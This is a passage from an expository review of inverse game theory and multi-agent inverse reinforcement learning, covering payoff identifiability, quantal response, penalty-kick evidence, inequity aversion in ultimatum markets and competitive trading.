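In the safe hunt, each hunter does better by hunting the stag whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. The dangerous hunt resembles Chicken. One hunter can leave without harm to himself while the other stays and suffers for it, but if both leave, the result is a disaster. Unlike the original stag hunt, this game has equilibria in which one hunter exploits the other.

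Both inferred games also lead to the wrong forecast if one hunter starts chasing hares. In the original game, the other hunter would follow, since 1 is better than 0, but in both the safe hunt and the dangerous hunt, the other hunter would stay with the stag.

Freihaut and Ramponi argue that this is worse than the ambiguity in single-agent IRL, because equilibria, unlike a lone agent's optimal plans, can differ in value. The difference is less clear than they suggest, because a lone agent that planned with a reward of zero could also do anything. Their point is stronger if the learner has found the true rewards, because two hunters with the true payoffs could still settle on hares and get 1 each instead of 3.

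Inferring the wrong game does further damage. An assistant that has inferred the dangerous hunt might compute one of its equilibria and send one hunter after the stag and the other after a hare, leaving both with nothing. Freihaut and Ramponi measure such failures by the most that any player could gain, under the true payoffs, by switching alone. Here that gain is 3, because the hunter chasing the hare could go back to the stag. The measure misses some losses. If the assistant sent both hunters after hares, the measure would be zero because neither could gain by switching alone, but each would be 2 worse off than before.

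As a remedy, they consider accepting only payoffs that preserve every equilibrium of the original game. Adding the hare equilibrium rules out both the safe and the dangerous hunt. But a learner would have to know all the equilibria, and in general even computing one is intractable. Knowing them all would still not be enough. Subtracting 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts the stag leaves the equilibria unchanged, yet each hunter now gets 0 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. A learner who knew every equilibrium therefore could not tell which one the hunters prefer. Freihaut and Ramponi turn instead to imperfect players, whose occasional worse choices give information about how much worse those choices are.

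### Estimating every game that fits

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) estimate the whole feasible set of payoff tables. They leave the choice among them until later, when an analyst may know more, such as that the game is symmetric. Their learner has to estimate two players' strategies from a list of the acts they chose, with n acts available to each player. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The paper studies how many observations the learner needs for its estimated set to be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. "Within ε" means that every payoff table in either set has a table in the other set whose entries all differ from its own by less than ε.

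If the players are in an exact equilibrium, there may be no such number. Suppose Ben and Ana both always come early. Then coming early is worth at least as much to Ana as coming late, and the advantage could be anything from 0 to 2. Now suppose she comes late one morning in 10,000. A perfect player never chooses an act that is even slightly worse than another, so the two acts must be worth exactly the same to her, which narrows her possible payoffs from a broad region to a line.

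A learner with 1,000 mornings on record has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen Ana come late, so it can't tell which set is right. The difference is large: a table where coming early pays 1 and coming late pays −1 belongs to the region but is a full unit away from anything on the line. More mornings don't settle it, because for any number of observations we can imagine an act rare enough to escape them. (With a real commuter, the likelier explanation is that she overslept.)

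Barbara and colleagues restore learnability by assuming a minimum play probability, π_min. Each player uses an act either never or at least that often. The number of observations needed in the worst case then grows like

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The part before the plus sign covers the observations needed to notice every act in use. For example, an act that someone chooses once in a hundred times still has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 298 observations. The rest covers the observations needed to estimate how often each act occurs, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. A very simple method achieves this rate. It counts how often each act occurred, treats those frequencies as the strategies, and returns every payoff table that satisfies the inequalities. No method can beat the rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

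The other way out is to allow approximate equilibria, where each player may fall short of their best result by up to α. If Ana comes late on 5 per cent of mornings and α is 0.2, her lateness tells the learner nothing about how bad being late is. Even if it cost her 2 each time, the largest amount possible, her average loss would be only 0.1. The sudden jump disappears, and for small ε the number of observations grows like

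(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α).

Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as many observations. A larger tolerance makes the set easier to estimate but includes more payoffs, and the analyst has to supply α.

Real records may also be inconsistent, so that only trivial payoffs fit all of them. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) looks for payoffs that minimise the total amount players could have gained by each changing their own choice while the others kept theirs. In a simulated market of competing producers, this method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an established family of methods gave degenerate estimates.

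None of this makes the feasible set smaller. After a million mornings of Ana and Ben both coming early, a learner may know the set almost perfectly, but it still contains the race, the pleasant early start and the game where nobody cares about anything. It would still help to know how far apart these candidates are. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) provides an algorithm that computes the diameter of the set of games consistent with the observations, and gives conditions under which the observations are varied enough to recover the game accurately.

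### Payoffs are easier to find than rivals

With many players, even writing down the payoffs is hard. Thirty drivers who each choose between two routes can produce more than a billion outcomes, and each driver has a payoff for every outcome. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies games that a few numbers can describe. In a congestion game, for instance, a driver's delay on a road depends only on how many others use it. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on the player's own act and those of a few neighbours. If each player has three neighbours and two possible acts, 16 numbers per player are enough to describe the payoffs, however many players there are.

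If the learner knows this structure, it can find payoffs that fit an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the game. This is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium, which is hard even with two players because everyone's probabilities have to be found at once and each player's best choice depends on the others'. A learner that already has the probabilities only has to solve linear inequalities, as in the football match, and can do so with a standard linear program. It can also combine several days of traffic, with different roads closed, by putting all the inequalities into one program.

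Fast computation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the all-zero answer by requiring each player's payoffs to add up to 1, but in graphical games, payoffs that are equal everywhere still meet this requirement. To avoid this, they suggest choosing the non-negative payoffs with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. But entropy is greatest when all the payoffs are equal, so the rule as written selects the answer it is meant to avoid.

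In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2024), Denizalp Goktas and colleagues give the learner a payoff formula with some unknown parameters and let it look up payoffs while it searches. Barbara and colleagues say this recovers one setting of the parameters, together with an equilibrium that matches the observed behaviour, whereas their own method returns the whole set that fits, using observed acts alone. The extra access is plausible in a market whose rules the analyst knows, but not at a junction, where nobody can look up what a crash is worth to Ana.

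The computation becomes hard when the learner doesn't know who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding the payoffs and the structure together is NP-hard for graphical games, so no efficient general method is known. They construct games in which the learner must decide which of three players is linked to a further player, and show that a method that could always do this could also solve a standard hard problem in logic.

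Whether Ben matters to Ana at all is a question of this kind. With two passengers, a learner can try both answers. But a platform with 300 passengers has 44,850 pairs of possible rivals, and although the hardness result concerns the worst case, a learner can't check every combination of those pairs.

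## Penalty kicks and what imperfect play reveals

Most of the methods so far assume that people play an equilibrium. Penalty kicks in football are one of the few real contests in which researchers can test this assumption. The ball travels too fast for the goalkeeper to wait to see where it is going, so the kicker and the goalkeeper choose sides at almost the same moment. The kick is a zero-sum game because one wants a goal and the other wants to stop it.

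The table gives invented chances of scoring for a kicker who is stronger on the right. Left and right are from the kicker's point of view.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 60% | 90% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker always shot right, goalkeepers would always dive right, and he would score 70 per cent of the time. He does better by mixing left and right. In equilibrium he shoots left four times in ten, the goalkeeper dives left four times in ten, and he scores 78 per cent of the time whichever side he picks.

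The theory predicts that a kicker will score equally often on both sides, because otherwise he should use the better side more. It also predicts that his choices will follow no pattern from one kick to the next, because a goalkeeper could exploit it. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found both in professional matches, as did Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose in 2002. Palacios-Huerta later found both in Diego Maradona's career penalties, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021). In tennis, Walker and Wooders reported in 2001 that players at Grand Slam tournaments won about equally often with different serves, as the theory predicts, but switched between them too often.

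### Other people, other games

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional footballers and college students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick, which the professionals had practised for years. The professionals again came very close to equilibrium, but the students did not. The result is disputed. John Wooders re-analysed the data in 2010 and found that the professionals' mixtures changed between the first and second halves of the session, and that the students were closer to the theory in this respect.

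Ordinary people's departures from equilibrium are large and depend on the game. Rey Biel's students came much closer to equilibrium in games with a fixed total than people did in a similar experiment where the total varied. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths, 2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories, so the departures were partly systematic. How well people responded, and how well they reasoned about the other player, depended on the game's complexity.

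A learner that assumes Nash equilibrium will therefore misread many people. But their mistakes also contain information that perfect play would hide.

### Why mistakes help

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, is an equilibrium of imperfect players, who choose better acts more often but not always. In its usual form, each player chooses act *a* with probability

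exp(λ × u(a)) / the sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over all the player's acts b.

Here u(a) is the average payoff from *a*, given how often the other players choose each of their acts, and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. This is the noisy model that gave a value of 2.2 for Ana's early mornings, except that now every player chooses noisily and responds to the others' noisy choices.

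Dividing the probability of one act by that of another and taking logarithms gives

log(probability of a / probability of b) = λ × (u(a) − u(b)).

Suppose someone chooses *a* 60 per cent of the time and *b* 40 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405, so *a* is worth 0.405 more than *b* if the precision is 1, and 0.203 more if it is 2. A perfect player who preferred *a* would never choose *b*, so the learner would find out which act was better but not by how much.

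A perfect player may also choose 60 to 40. The kicker in the example does so because the two sides are worth the same to him. A learner that assumes Nash equilibrium infers from his record that the two sides do not differ in value, while one that assumes quantal response infers a positive gap. The next table shows how similar perfect and imperfect play can look. It counts a goal as 1 and gives the imperfect players a precision of 10.

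| | Perfect players | Imperfect players |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 40% | 39% |
| Goalkeeper dives left | 40% | 49% |
| Kicks to the left that score | 78% | 75% |
| Kicks to the right that score | 78% | 80% |

The kicker's choices are almost identical across the columns. The columns differ in the goalkeeper's diving, which is close to random, and in the success rates, which the kicker fails to equalise. A standard test needs about 1,100 kicks to each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 75 and 80 per cent. A single career is far too short for that, so we can't tell from Maradona's record which column he belongs in. A pooled data set might be large enough. LSE describes an updated analysis by Palacios-Huerta of more than 9,000 penalties taken between 1995 and 2008.

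Some ambiguities remain even when people make mistakes. In both the race on the platform and the version in which Ana and Ben simply like early mornings, coming early is worth 1 more than coming late, whatever the other does. At a precision of 1, Ana comes early 73 per cent of the time in both games. How often she lapses shows how strongly she prefers coming early, but not whether she would be better off if Ben came late.

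### From frequencies to payoffs

Liao and colleagues turn this idea into a method for zero-sum games. Each act that a player has, other than one reference act, gives one equation:

average payoff of the act − average payoff of the reference act = log(frequency of the act / frequency of the reference act) / λ.

For players with m and n acts, these are the m + n − 2 equations mentioned earlier. They are linear in the weights of the known features because the learner can observe all the frequencies.

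A penalty gives two equations, which is too few for the four payoffs in the table. Suppose, though, that the learner knows a little about football: the chance of scoring is the same on both sides when the goalkeeper guesses wrong, and it drops by some amount L or R when he correctly guesses left or right. The imperfect players' frequencies then give

0.489 L − 0.511 R = 0.0443 (the kicker's advantage from shooting right),

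0.391 L − 0.609 R = −0.0044 (the goalkeeper's advantage from diving left).

The solution, up to rounding, is L = 0.3 and R = 0.2, the true values. With perfect players, both equations become 0.4 L − 0.6 R = 0, and the learner can conclude only that a correct guess reduces the kicker's scoring chance by one and a half times as much on the left as on the right. The drops could be 30 and 20 percentage points, or 3 and 2.

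The second equation added nothing there because it repeated the first. Liao and colleagues' rank condition rules this out by requiring as many independent equations as weights.

They tested the method on simulated players who followed the model exactly. In one set of games, one player had four acts and the other had six, and the payoffs depended on two weights. As the number of observed rounds rose from 1,000 to a million, the estimated payoffs converged on the true ones, with the error roughly halving each time the data quadrupled. In another set, each player had six acts and the payoffs depended on six weights. Too few of the ten equations were independent to determine the weights, so the estimated payoffs didn't converge on the true ones, but the play they predicted did converge on the true play.

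A game with several steps gave a similar result. Increasing the number of observed games from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in predicted play by about two thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but cut the error in the inferred rewards by only about 40 per cent, from 2.46 to 1.44. A learner can therefore predict competitors' play very well while still being wrong about what they want.

### How much is at stake, or how careful the player is

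To find L and R, the learner had to divide by the precision, which Liao and colleagues take as known. Play depends only on payoff times precision, so if the learner had assumed a precision of 20 instead of 10, it would have found 0.15 and 0.1, which would have fitted the players' choices just as well. For the same reason, a careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, examine the case where the precision is unknown.

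They remedy this with a normalisation, assuming that the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is a known number, usually 1. The method first solves an ordinary least-squares problem to find the weights multiplied by the precision, then rescales the result to the required size. The scaling factor gives the precision. Virk and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their acts equally often.

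They compared this with the older approach of assuming a value for the precision, using simulated games with ten actions for each player, five weights and a true precision of 0.5.

| Precision | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the size of the weights known | 0.12 |
| Assumed to be 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| Assumed to be 0.25 | 1.04 |

The large errors are about as large as the arithmetic predicts. A learner that assumes the players are twice as precise as they are will estimate weights at half their true size, and one that assumes they are half as precise will estimate weights at twice their true size. The good result in the first row depends on assuming the correct size for the weights. If that size is wrong, the estimated weights and the estimated randomness of play are both wrong by the same factor, although the estimated relative importance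 of the features is still correct.

For some purposes relative importance is enough. A football analyst also has an outside measure of the stakes, since goals are on the record. There is no such record of how much a person wants to win, and this matters for the rivalry weight k. In a contest for a fixed prize, k multiplies everything a player has at stake by 1 + k, so what the learner can find from play is λ × (1 + k). Imagine that one act wins, on average, 0.203 more of the prize than another. Each of these people will choose it 60 per cent of the time:

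- an indifferent player (k = 0) with a precision of 2;
- a spiteful player (k = 1) with a precision of 1;
- a mild altruist (k = −0.5) with a precision of 4.

A larger k therefore looks like greater precision. Someone who badly wants the other side to lose will seem merely good at the game. Virk and colleagues' normalisation doesn't help, because it scales everybody's weights to the same size and so moves the effect of k into the precision. Their method and the one from Liao and colleagues also assume that the two players have the same precision, so a spiteful kicker facing an indifferent goalkeeper would not fit either model.

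A learner could measure someone's precision in a task where nobody else gains or loses, then apply that estimate to the contest. This works only if people are equally precise in both. Zhu and colleagues' results make that doubtful, at least when one task is more complex than the other.

### Two earlier methods

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a way to learn from imperfect competitors well before this. Its method uses regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching to a different act. An exact equilibrium requires players to have no regret, but this method requires only that its predicted play have no more regret than the observed play, whatever weights the players give to things like time and fuel. Many predictions usually meet this condition, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability over the outcomes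 as evenly as the condition allows. It also lets the players coordinate through a shared signal, like the drivers at the traffic light, so its predictions are related to correlated equilibrium.

The test was a simulated rush hour with seven drivers and four routes, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best predictions after seeing only 16 of them. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better predictions only after about 10,000 observations. The method could also forecast traffic in altered versions of the game. The table gives its prediction error, where lower is better. Treating all outcomes as equally likely would score about 6.8, and knowing the true behaviour would score about 2.7.

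| Change to the game | Standard statistical model | Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

These are tests of prediction, and in that respect the method resembles the neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained. In a longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) call behaviour the only observable quantity and concentrate on estimating it. They extend the method to collections of different games and apply it to real data, including hotel chains' decisions about entering markets in Texas.

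*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces a new equilibrium for large games with many steps. Nash equilibrium was unsuitable because it does not allow for mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium does, but it defines play only as the solution to a set of equations, which makes it hard to calculate how probable a given record of play is. In the new approach, players take turns revising their acts, each choosing by the quantal response formula while the others' current acts stay fixed. After enough rounds, the frequency of each combination of acts settles down, and those frequencies are the new equilibrium.

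The method trains two programs against each other. One generates play, and the other learns to distinguish it from the recorded play, using a formula that contains an estimate of each player's reward. As the first program improves, the second has to improve its estimates too. The theory is simplest when all the players share one reward, and the method relies on an approximation when they compete.

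*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reports correlations between learned and true rewards of 0.88 and 0.85 in two cooperative tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.61 for an earlier imitation method. In a competitive task the correlations were lower, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.45 for the earlier method. Multiplying all of a player's rewards by 2 leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation is not evidence that the learned rewards reflect the right stakes or, in a fixed-prize contest, the right k.

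A newer method has since outperformed Yu and colleagues' method. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in three simulated settings. In a game where two players collect some gems alone and others together, the original players scored 14.4 each, the new method 13.1 and Yu and colleagues' method 2.0. At a junction with four cars, where crashes lose points, the corresponding scores were 1.72, 1.71 and −1.62. The new method is simple largely because it averages each player's prospects over what the others usually do. The averages therefore describe a player's prospects against those particular opponents, which is a familiar limit.

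### Errors that aren't random

Bergerson reviewed this field for the AI safety division of the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Bergerson argues that an AI system needs a realistic account of how people behave if it is to learn what they want from their social behaviour, and that Nash equilibrium isn't one. It requires people to be right about one another's strategies, and finding an equilibrium can take more computation than any person could manage. A flock of ducks offered food at two places, however, does divide itself between them much as the equilibrium predicts. Bergerson recommends looser concepts, including correlated equilibrium and the one that Yu and colleagues devised, as well as methods that model how people reason about each other.

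The review's evidence is weaker than its argument. Lin and colleagues tested a correlated-equilibrium method and a Nash method on two small grid games. Both methods recovered the rewards almost perfectly, while single-agent IRL had errors of around 0.3. But the simulated players made no mistakes, so the comparison couldn't show which equilibrium concept works better for people who do. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) keeps Nash equilibrium but doesn't assume that the observed players reached it. It computes the best possible play under a guessed reward, compares the recorded play with it, and adjusts the guess to narrow the gap. As Bergerson points out, this still assumes that the players were reasonably good.

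The most useful part of the review is its distinction between noise and bias. When a footballer misplaces passes because it is raining, the errors are noise. A footballer who overrates whatever is close to him has a bias, and he will keep shooting when he should pass to a distant teammate. A learner that accounts only for noise will wrongly infer that he likes shooting, and more data will strengthen that inference.

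Quantal response can't absorb every bias, even with the precision left free. Bergerson's example is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices:

1. $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
2. an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Write u for what each prize is worth to someone. In both choices, the advantage of the first option over the second is

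0.11 × u($1 million) − 0.10 × u($5 million) − 0.01 × u(nothing).

Since the advantage is the same, quantal response predicts that the majority will go the same way both times, at any precision above zero and for any values of the prizes, but the majority actually switches. Haynam and colleagues, who tested their method only on simulated experts, likewise warn that human biases may not fit this kind of model.

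The alternative is to model particular biases or limits on reasoning. Bergerson describes a method by Tian, Tomizuka and Sun that gives each person a depth of reasoning. People at the lowest level ignore what others are thinking, those at the next level respond to people at the lowest, and so on. The learner infers this depth along with the reward and doesn't need to assume an equilibrium. But the method treats each person's depth as constant. When Tian and colleagues applied it to recordings of drivers forced to merge, the depths seemed to fluctuate at the start, while the drivers were still competing over who would go first.

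## Competing sellers, and how fair people come to look selfish

When many people compete for the same deal, what any one of them wants may have no effect on the result, whereas in a penalty kick, what each of the two players wants affects it.

### One bidder and nine

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing. Real proposers offer far more. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from experiments in several countries. Of these, 71 per cent gave the responder between 0.4 and 0.5 of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent gave less than 0.2. Even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income, 57 per cent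 of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer half because he likes equal shares or because he fears a refusal. The dictator game removes the second reason, since nobody can refuse. *Social Preferences and Competition* (Schmidt, 2009) reports that people give considerably less in the dictator game, which means that much of the generosity in the ultimatum game is strategic.

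In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues added competition to the ultimatum game. Nine proposers each offered a share of the money to a single responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest offer. The winning proposer kept the rest, a random draw settled ties, and the other eight got nothing. The researchers ran this market in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, and within five or six rounds the responder was taking everything in every session. In the ordinary ultimatum game, which they ran in the same countries, 70 per cent of the final offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money.

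### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt wanted one theory to cover both results. They assume that some people care only about money and that others also dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. For a person in a group of n,

utility = own money − α/(n − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − β/(n − 1) × (total amount by which others are behind).

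Here α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. With two people and a β of 0.5, someone who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person.

The formula amounts to a rivalry weight k that changes with a person's position. With two people, k is α/(1 + α) when she is behind and −β/(1 − β) when she is ahead. If α is 1 and β is 0.6, her k is 0.5 when she is behind and −1.5 when she is ahead. As a dictator she would give money away until the two of them were level and then stop, which no single k can explain. (The formula still fails for the many dictators who give something, but less than half.)

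In the ultimatum game, a responder accepts a share s below one half only if s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α/(1 + 2α). With an α of 1, she refuses anything under a third. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. With these responders, a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering a third, which nine in ten would accept. A learner that ignored the threat of refusal would infer that he is fairly generous.

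### Why fair proposers bid everything away

In the market, it is the fair people who are easy to misread. Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 2 states that the responder ends up with everything whatever α and β the players have. The argument runs as follows:

1. The responder accepts any offer of at least half, because refusing would cost her too much. If the top offer were so low that she refused it, a proposer could do better by offering half.
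2. Suppose the top offer is below the whole sum. A proposer who has made a lower offer gets nothing and has to watch others get something. By bidding slightly above the top offer, she would get some money and turn part of the inequality to her advantage.
3. If all nine proposers make the same offer, each wins one time in nine. Any of them could make sure of winning by adding a tiny amount.
4. The bidding can stop only when at least two proposers offer everything. No proposer can then change the outcome alone.

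In the table's example, the sum is 100, the best rival offer is 80, and a proposer must decide whether to bid 81. The numbers are her utilities under the formula.

| Proposer | Loses to the offer of 80 | Wins with 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money (α = 0, β = 0) | 0 | 19 |
| Dislikes inequality (α = 1, β = 0.6) | −11.1 | 2.0 |
| Hates being behind (α = 4, β = 0.6) | −44.4 | −18.7 |
| Enjoys being ahead (α = 0.5, β = −0.5) | −5.6 | 24.0 |

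All four bid 81. The proposer who hates being behind is miserable either way, but she is less miserable if she wins. In fact, whenever the responder accepts an offer of at least half, every proposer's utility is

(1 + 2α/9 − 8β/9) × own money − 100α/9.

As in a contest for a fixed prize, the multiplier is positive (here for any β below 1) and the last term is constant, so all these proposers rank their prospects exactly as someone who cares only about money would.

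A learner that began with even odds on whether the proposers were fair-minded should still have them after seeing the responder take everything, and more sessions of the same kind would not change this. The early rounds might help a little. Fehr and Schmidt note that people in such games usually start out closer to equal shares than the equilibrium is, but their theory doesn't cover how play changes over time. Mistakes are also hard to use, because a larger multiplier looks like greater precision.

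The last row of the table matters most for rivalry. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but they leave them out because they have "virtually no impact on equilibrium behavior" in the games they study. In the market, these people only outbid more eagerly. As responders in the ultimatum game, they decide by α, like everyone else. As proposers who know the responder's limit, they offer exactly that limit, as does anyone who cares only about money. A learner could therefore watch all these games without discovering which players wanted to beat the others.

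### Competing responders

In 1997, Güth, Marchand and Rullière had responders compete instead of proposers. One proposer offered a share of a sum to five responders, each of whom had already stated the lowest share they would accept. One responder was then picked at random from those whose minimum the offer met. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders had set their minimum at zero and another 9 per cent at 2 per cent of the sum. The average offer had dropped to 15 per cent, and every offer was below 25 per cent. This was one small experiment, and behaviour was probably still changing when it ended.

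Refusing is pointless here if somebody else will accept. With the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt suggest, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five responders will accept any offer. By their formula, five responders who all had an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 could refuse any offer below about 22 per cent, provided that each expected the other four to refuse too. The same person would accept even an offer of zero if she expected another responder to accept it, and would insist on a third if she faced the proposer alone. Because her limit depends on how many other responders there are and what she expects them to do, a learner would be wrong to take any one of these limits as a measure of her sense of fairness.

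### Letting a proposer withdraw

Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rule change that would make fairness matter again. The responder may choose any offer, not just the highest, and the proposer she chooses may then withdraw, in which case nobody gets anything. If everyone cared only about money, the change would make no difference.

If the responder chooses an offer of 80 from the proposer with an α of 4, honouring it would give that proposer a utility of −17.3, so she prefers to withdraw and leave everyone with nothing. She would honour an offer of 50, which gives her a utility of 23.3. A responder who fears a withdrawal may therefore choose 50 over 80, which weakens the competition to bid higher.

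A learner could also infer something about motives from withdrawals. A proposer who gives up 20 to stop someone else from getting 80 does not care only about money. She might dislike inequality or be spiteful in general, since anyone with a constant k of 0.5 would also withdraw the 80 and honour the 50. To separate these motives, the learner would have to see what she does when she is ahead.

Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, points out that the original rules let the responder accept only the highest offer or nothing, so she could not choose an equal split over a better offer. If she could, and if her β were above 0.9, all the proposers would offer half. Few people are likely to dislike being ahead that strongly, but Shaked is right that the competitive result depends on this rule as well as on the number of bidders.

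### A dispute over the evidence

Shaked's larger complaint is about how Fehr and Schmidt chose their values of α and β. They said they had derived these values from ultimatum games, and they then used them to explain other experiments. One of these was a public good game in which each of four players could pay into a pool, and every unit paid in returned 0.4 units to each player. By the final round, most players paid in little or nothing. When the same people could also pay to fine one another, about 80 per cent paid in everything.

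An offer of half in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5, or that he fears a refusal. Fehr and Schmidt gave 40 per cent of people a β of exactly 0.6. Their explanation of the game with fines needs some people with a β of at least 0.6, but a value of 0.84 would have weakened their account of the competing responders by cutting the predicted chance of a selfish outcome from 83 to 50 per cent. The ultimatum data also don't show whether people with a high α also have a high β, because no one appears in both roles, yet the calculation for the game with fines assumes that they do.

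A learner faces the same difficulty with the feasible payoff set. Many combinations of α and β fit the ultimatum data, and Fehr and Schmidt picked one that also suited the other games. Shaked and Ken Binmore continued the criticism in a 2010 article. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had offered a check on consistency, which their original paper called "rather crude", and that they had since used the same values to predict behaviour in new experiments on contracts. This is a fair defence of the theory as a working hypothesis, but it doesn't make the values identifiable.

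Proposition 2 holds for any values, so the dispute does not undermine it. For the same reason, the result in Roth's market is not evidence for the theory: as Shaked observes, any mixture of people would have produced it.

### Shopping as if selfish

Most markets have many goods and no single responder. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, give a condition under which people who care about others will buy and sell exactly as if they didn't. They call it separability: a person's ranking of the things she might buy for herself does not depend on what other people have or could afford. Her utility then has the form

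V(m(her own goods), other people's goods, everyone's budgets),

where m measures how well off she is apart from any comparison, and V rises with m. In a large market, Ana's shopping changes neither the prices nor what Ben buys. The best she can do is to make m as large as possible, and someone indifferent to Ben would do the same. The converse also holds under mild technical assumptions, so anyone whose purchases never respond to other people's goods or budgets must have separable preferences. Both the rivalry weight and Fehr and Schmidt's formula meet the condition, provided that people always prefer more for themselves.

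A 2009 draft by Dufwenberg and colleagues includes an extreme example, a "hateful society" of two people who each subtract twice the other's well-being from their own. Both would rather see all the goods destroyed than divide them equally. Yet if they took market prices as given, they would trade just like two people with no ill will. An assistant that learned their wants from their purchases and then gave them both more of what they bought would make both worse off by their own standards.

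Behaviour can also hide kindness. Schmidt describes a society in which the rich care about the poor, but no one gives because a single person's gift would cost the giver money and barely reduce poverty. If all the rich gave, everyone would be better off, including them. A learner that saw no gifts might conclude that the rich didn't care, and never suggest a tax that they would welcome.

### Where motives show again

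Schmidt argues that social motives have no effect in competitive markets only if preferences are separable and contracts are complete. A complete contract specifies everything each side has to deliver in all circumstances.

The first condition tends to fail under uncertainty. If two investments have the same expected return and risk but don't rise and fall together, an investor who cares only about her own wealth buys some of each to reduce her risk. One who is afraid of falling behind her friends buys whatever they hold, so that they all gain or lose together. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, likewise find that people with social preferences typically don't behave as if selfish under uncertainty. An investor's portfolio is therefore evidence about her motives, though not conclusive, since friends may also buy the same things because they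 have heard the same news.

Jobs don't meet the second condition, because no contract can describe everything a worker should do. In laboratory labour markets, employers who offer higher wages get more effort on average, even when workers could take the money and do the minimum work. Schmidt reports an experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr in which effort, on a scale of 1 to 10, averaged 3.3 when employers and workers met only once and 6.9 when employers could rehire the same people. The increase doesn't measure fairness, because selfish workers also gain by appearing fair while there are future wages to earn. In theory they start to shirk only near the end, so the final rounds are the most informative about fairness.

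### Traders who bid at random

A market's results may depend little on the traders' abilities. In the 1940s, Edward Chamberlin had his Harvard students haggle in pairs over an imaginary good, and prices varied widely. Vernon Smith, one of Chamberlin's students, later made all bids and offers public and let people trade for several rounds. Prices then settled quickly at the level where supply equals demand. In a version by Holt, Langan and Villamil, prices settled at that level even when it gave all the gains to one side.

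In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that chose their bids and offers at random. The only restriction was a budget rule: no buyer could bid more than the good was worth to it, and no seller could ask less than its cost. These programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did, so the human traders' success need not have come from skill or self-interest.

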